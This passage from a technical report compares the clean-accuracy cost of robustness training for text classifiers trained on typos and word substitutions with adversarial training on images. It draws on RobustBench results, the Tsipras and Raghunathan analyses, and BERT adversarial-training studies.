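The easiest check is to measure clean training accuracy by running each finished model on the original, unedited training examples with dropout switched off. The accuracy in the training log can't be used for this because it comes from noisy text. The developer then sorts the clean test errors by whether they involve rare words or names. Finally, the developer trains new models to see whether the drop in clean accuracy changes with more data or a larger model. Any added examples should get the same noise as the rest, or the share of clean text will change as well. A developer without more data can train both models on half of the existing set and check whether the drop grows.

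| Likely cause | Clean accuracy compared with the baseline | Errors on rare words and names | More data | Larger model | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Training similar, test lower | Rise for words one edit away from a commoner word | Little effect | Helps if it uses context better | Block edits that turn common words into rarer ones, and leave whole sentences clean |
| Too little data | Training similar, test lower | Rise most | Cost shrinks | Little effect | Keep the full clean set, draw new edits every epoch, label more text |
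| Too few steps | Both lower, loss still falling | Rise with all other errors | Little effect | Unclear | Train longer |
| Too little capacity | Both lower, loss flat | Rise with all other errors | Little effect | Cost shrinks | Use a larger model or a lower noise rate |
| Lost information | Both similar or slightly lower, with lower confidence | Rise for names, numbers and very short texts | Little effect | Little effect | Lower the noise rate, leave names and numbers alone |
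| Failed run | Both far lower, very different between seeds | Rise everywhere | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Lower the learning rate and repeat |
| Less overfitting (a gain) | Training similar or lower, test higher | Often fall | Gain shrinks | Gain may grow | Keep the noise |

Most of this table is based on reasoning rather than experiments. The CLIP experiment supports the remedy for collisions, and the results on unseen word pairs support the last row. But no study seems to have tested whether these patterns reliably distinguish between the causes in models trained on typos.

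Suppose the baseline gets 99% of the clean training examples and 92.0% of the test examples right, while the noise-trained model gets 99% and 90.5%. Because their training accuracy is equal, a lack of capacity or training steps is an unlikely cause of the 1.5-point drop in test accuracy. If the drop grows to 3 points when both models train on half the data, too little data is the best explanation. If it stays near 1.5 points and the new errors cluster on words like "form", collisions are more likely. The difference between two drops is noisier than either drop alone, so this comparison needs several seeds and a large test set.

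Causes can also occur together, and one pass through the table can't separate them. It makes sense to start with the two changes that take only a few lines of code, generating new edits every epoch and filtering out collisions, and then to measure clean accuracy again before adding more data or moving to a larger model.

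## Comparison with adversarial training on images

The idea that robustness lowers clean accuracy comes mostly from work on images. Raghunathan and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the model made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. In text, HotFlip reported a small gain in clean accuracy, and Pruthi and colleagues reported a loss of 0.7 points.

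An attacker on images usually has a budget for each colour value in the picture. On CIFAR-10 the standard limit is 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The attack changes all the values at once and repeats the following update, where δ is the change made so far:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\; -\tfrac{8}{255},\; \tfrac{8}{255}\big)$$

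Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. With α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction use the whole budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such steps for each training image, so training takes about nine times as much computation.

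### Where the gap stands now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from it with normally trained ones. The table covers the 90 models for which he found a published score for the same architecture with normal training:

| Test | Largest change allowed | Models | Average clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 41 | 7.9 points |
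| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 points |

Bunzel took the baselines from papers and model collections, so part of each gap may come from different training recipes or extra data. The averages also include models from as early as 2018.

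The best models do better than these averages. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Nobody seems to have published a normally trained version of its exact network, but related networks reach 95 to 96% with normal training, so adversarial training probably lowers its clean accuracy by around 2 points. The best normally trained model of any design reaches 99.5%, so a developer who picks the robust model instead loses almost 6 points.

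Bunzel gives a gap of 20.2 points for the CIFAR-100 leader, but this is probably a mistake. The implied baseline of 95.34% is the same one he uses for a similar network on CIFAR-10. A related network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the leader's 75.1% a loss of 5.6 points.

Much of the progress came with more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, but image generators can produce many more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million examples, with about seven generated pictures for each real one, and reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. The network was also very large, which may explain part of the improvement.

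They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computation developers add. To find out why, three of the researchers and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their best model, and judged that 727 of them, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their labels. In about two fifths of those 727, at least two of the three researchers saw the same wrong object as the model. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change the right answer for some pictures, much as a typo can turn "bear" into "beer".

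The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard doesn't include later progress. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a version of CLIP from scratch on web-scale image data. It correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images and 60.0% of attacked ones, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's CLIP. But the robust model was larger and had more training data, so the loss of clean accuracy at equal size and data could be well above 1.8 points. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, the robust model scored 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's CLIP.

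Some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the normal budget. Weakening the attack on only those images raised clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, whereas weakening it on the other images made the model much less robust. The same experiment would be easy to try with typos, by making milder edits to texts that the model only just classifies correctly.

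### One reliable clue and many weak ones

Researchers disagree about whether the cost would survive with unlimited data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which it would. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model sees two kinds of clue:

- One reliable clue equals *y* with probability *p*, for example 95%, and −*y* otherwise.
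- Each of *d* weak clues comes from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

With 10,000 weak clues and η = 0.03, a single weak clue has the right sign only 51% of the time. But their average has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. Normal training therefore relies on the weak clues, which together are more accurate than the reliable one.

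An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak clues from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time, although the shift is tiny compared with each clue's spread. The reliable clue is still close to +1 or −1, so its sign doesn't change.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (here δ is the clean error rate), then

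$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable clue has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The factor comes from examples that look the same but have different labels. After the attack, 95% of positive examples have a positive reliable clue and weak clues that look negative. Among clean negative examples, 5% look the same way because their reliable clue is wrong. The classifier has to give both groups the same answer. If it calls them positive, it gains up to 95 points on attacked positives and loses up to 5 points on clean negatives, a ratio of 19 to 1.

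The argument that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy fails here because the attack changes which label is most likely given the model's input. The same may be partly true of real data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that a normally trained linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while a robust one ignored them. Normal training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

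Text also has weak clues, such as the punctuation that helped Brom and Weigang's model recognise fake news. But an attacker who can change only one letter cannot reverse thousands of these clues at once.

### A staircase with missing steps

Raghunathan and colleagues show that robustness can also reduce clean accuracy when a single predictor is best for both. In their example, the input is a number and the correct output is that number rounded to the nearest integer, so the correct function looks like a staircase. Nearly all inputs are exact integers, and the rest lie slightly to either side of one. The attacker can move an integer to one of these neighbouring points without changing the correct output.

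A straight line fits the integers perfectly, and a normally trained model can learn it from a few examples. Robust training also requires the same output slightly to either side of each training point, so the model has to learn flat steps. If the training data contain 2 and 5 but not 3 or 4, the robustly trained model has no information about the steps in between and may get them wrong, while the straight line gets them right.

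In simulations with 40 training examples, the robust model generalised badly. With 25,000 examples, the training data covered every step, and the robust model did better than the normally trained one. Failed optimisation can't explain the poor generalisation, because the loss in this task is convex. Training on randomly chosen neighbouring points instead of the worst ones also raised the error when there were few examples, so random noise is not always harmless.

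Robust self-training can fill in the missing steps without more human labels, because the normally trained model has learned the line and labels new integers correctly. With 1,000 extra unlabelled points, robust self-training had about the same clean error as normal training. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite a study by some of the same researchers, in which unlabelled images raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

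The two accounts differ on how more training data should affect the clean-accuracy cost, and the early experiments also conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the cost shrank as the subsets grew. On MNIST, their robust models were more accurate than standard models on clean digits with little data and equally accurate with more. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier MNIST result to a better initialisation.

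Later work mostly supports the finite-data explanation. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, both the normal and the robust model classified 100% of the training images correctly, so a lack of capacity was not the problem. With hundreds of millions of generated images, the loss of clean accuracy seems to have fallen from about 8 points to about 2. But more data can't help with attacked images that no longer fit their labels, so a small conflict between clean accuracy and robustness probably remains at the standard perturbation budget.

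### Replacing whole words

Attacks that replace words fall between typos and pixel changes. The attacker may be able to change every word, just as an image attack can change every pixel, but each change is a discrete switch from one word to another. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight similar words for each word, such as "movies" for "films". With these substitutions, a typical review in IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, has about 10³¹ possible versions.

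Each text has too many allowed versions to check one by one, so the model was trained to minimize an upper limit on the loss. For each word, a program draws a box around the vectors of all its allowed replacements, then calculates the range of values each number inside the network could take. If a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and *b* between −0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.1 and 1.3. Repeating this through every layer gives a limit on the final loss that holds for every version of the text.

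The table shows one model for each task. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89% → 81% | 7.9% → 75.0% | 0.1% → 74.2% |
| SNLI | 83% → 79% | 40.5% → 75.0% | 2.3% → 72.7% |

These costs are about as large as those on images, but they seem to have a different cause. The robust IMDB model classified only 86% of its clean training reviews correctly, which is lower than the normal model's test accuracy. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. One possible reason is that the boxes contain many vectors that belong to no allowed word, so the model has to withstand attacks that cannot happen. Typos would probably make this worse because a word has far more than eight possible misspellings.

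Ordinary adversarial training with word replacements has had mixed effects on clean accuracy. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) replaced words with synonyms that moved a text's vector towards the boundary between two labels. Fine-tuning models on the attacked texts gradually lowered clean accuracy on IMDB but not on the news dataset AG-News.

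Altered meanings don't explain that difference well. People's labelling accuracy fell from 92% on the original IMDB reviews to 90% on the attacked ones, and from 90% to 81% on news. The attack therefore seems to have confused people more on the task where adversarial training did no harm, though each figure comes from only 100 texts.

### A disagreement about BERT

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, report that training on attacked text usually raises clean accuracy. Their method, A2T, uses the gradient to find the most important words and replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms. Before each adversarial epoch, it attacks training texts until it has altered examples equal in number to 20% of the training set, then adds them to the clean data.

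A variant called A2T-MLM asks a language model which words would fit the context. Such words can change the meaning, since "terrible" fits "the film was ..." as well as "wonderful" does. The table gives clean accuracy with normal training and the change with each method, averaged over three seeds:

| Dataset | Model | Normal | Near-synonyms (A2T) | Words that fit the context (A2T-MLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
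| IMDB | BERT | 93.97 | +0.52 | −0.92 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 95.26 | +0.31 | −0.55 |
| Short film reviews | BERT | 85.40 | +0.21 | −1.60 |
| Short film reviews | RoBERTa | 87.52 | +0.51 | −1.03 |
| Yelp reviews | BERT | 96.34 | +0.34 | −0.49 |
| Yelp reviews | RoBERTa | 97.26 | +0.19 | −0.42 |
| SNLI | BERT | 90.29 | −0.13 | −2.42 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 91.56 | −0.40 | −3.00 |

Replacing words with near-synonyms raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases, while replacing them with words that fit the context lowered it in all eight. The two methods differ mainly in where the replacement words come from, so this is good evidence that the loss in clean accuracy depends on whether the edits leave the correct label unchanged. The largest losses were on SNLI, where changing one word can easily change whether one sentence follows from another.

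Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, tested the same two methods and several others. For BERT on IMDB, they report:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average success of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.49 | 63.8% |
| Near-synonyms (A2T) | 92.59 | 59.5% |
| Words that fit the context (A2T-MLM) | 92.70 | 49.2% |
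| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 92.63 | 52.6% |
| Translation into another language and back | 93.44 | 41.6% |
| Worst-case shifts of the word vectors | 93.80 | 66.2% |

In this comparison, A2T lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points, while Yoo and Qi found a gain of 0.5 with the same method, model family and dataset. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain a difference of 1.4 points. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that replacing words sometimes changes a text's meaning and makes its label wrong, but wrong labels should have affected Yoo and Qi's models too.

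It seems more likely that the training worked better in one study than in the other. Yoo and Qi's A2T training cut the success rate of the A2T attack on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%, but Altinisik and colleagues' version cut it only from 59.5% to 51.1%. Against another attack, TextFooler, Yoo and Qi's model became more robust, while Altinisik and colleagues' became less so. The latter model was therefore worse on both clean and attacked text, which one would not expect from a tradeoff between the two.

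Extra training is also unlikely to explain the gains that Yoo and Qi report. They added a similar number of new examples made by two methods that don't use the model being trained, one of which was translating text into another language and back. On IMDB, those examples changed BERT's clean accuracy by at most 0.03 points. The gains from A2T are still small. I would not count on them, and would expect anything from a gain of half a point to a loss of one point.

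Altinisik and colleagues got their best clean accuracy by shifting the word vectors during training, but the four attacks then succeeded slightly more often than against the normal model. The shifts were very small and matched no real word, so they probably acted as regularisation. Because clean accuracy rose without any added protection against the attacks, this result is not evidence against a tradeoff between the two.

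### Why the cost is usually smaller in text

The settings differ in several ways at once:

| | Images | Word replacements | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change | Every colour value, slightly | Many or all words, to similar ones | From one letter per text to a letter in every word |
| Training goal | Worst case | Worst case | Average for random edits, worst case for chosen ones |
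| Search during training | About ten gradient steps per picture | Greedy search on some texts, or a limit covering every version | None, one gradient, or many trial edits |
| Pretraining | Often none | From word vectors only to all of BERT | From none to all of BERT |
| Edits that change the label | About 7% of test pictures, for one very robust model | Rare for near-synonyms, more common for words that fit the context | Collisions, changed numbers and very heavy noise |

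The strength of the training attack probably explains the most. When text models gain a lot of robustness, they tend to lose clean accuracy at a rate similar to image models. The table compares the image result with the two tasks of Jia and colleagues and two defences against typos from earlier in this report:

| Training | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack gained | Lost per 10 points gained |
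|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel changes | 7.9 | 42 | 1.9 |
| IMDB, word replacements | 8 | 67 | 1.2 |
| SNLI, word replacements | 4 | 35 | 1.2 |
| BERT on film reviews, typos found by Charmer | 5.2 | 36 | 1.4 |
| BERT on six tasks, words grouped by shared typos | 10.1 | 65 | 1.6 |

The budgets and attacks differ, so these rates are only a rough guide. Many of the smallest losses of clean accuracy in text come from training that gave little protection, such as that of Pruthi and colleagues. Image models also lose less clean accuracy when trained against weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 4.0 points with the smaller budget and 7.9 with the larger one. In text, HotFlip is an exception, with better accuracy under attack and no measured loss of clean accuracy, and so are the CLIP text encoders on news topics.

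Text experiments probably understate the loss in clean accuracy because most use easy tasks with two to four classes. With the same pixel budget, robust image models lost an average of 7.9 points with ten classes and 14.0 with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also has fewer images per class, so the number of classes may not be the only reason. The CLIP text encoders lost almost nothing on four news topics, but up to 21 points on the thousand classes of ImageNet when edits could produce real words.

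A2T and the CLIP experiment show that it matters in text whether edits keep the label, but it is less clear that this explains the difference from images. Most pixel changes also keep the label, and adversarial training on images still lowers clean accuracy substantially.

The evidence on pretraining is weaker. Pretraining may protect clean accuracy in BERT, but it doesn't always do so in image models. Wang, Xie and colleagues report one experiment in which adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered a pretrained CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.5% to 74.9%, but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy from 70.8% to 19.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet might have caused part of that loss.

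Training on random typos may reduce clean accuracy only slightly even if the worst-case tradeoff holds. In the example with 10,000 weak clues, suppose that random noise shifts each clue by 0.06, with up and down equally likely. The shifts almost cancel when the clues are averaged, so a classifier that uses the average stays about 99.86% accurate, and training on this noise would leave it essentially unchanged. An attacker who can shift each clue by the same amount but chooses the directions can reduce that classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. Any classifier that withstands this attack well must lose several points of clean accuracy.

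To test whether text avoids the tradeoff, researchers would need to train against a strong search for adversarial examples until the model withstands new attacks, then measure clean accuracy on a task with many similar classes. The baseline should have the same pretraining, data and number of training steps. Most experiments with typos have fallen far short of these conditions.
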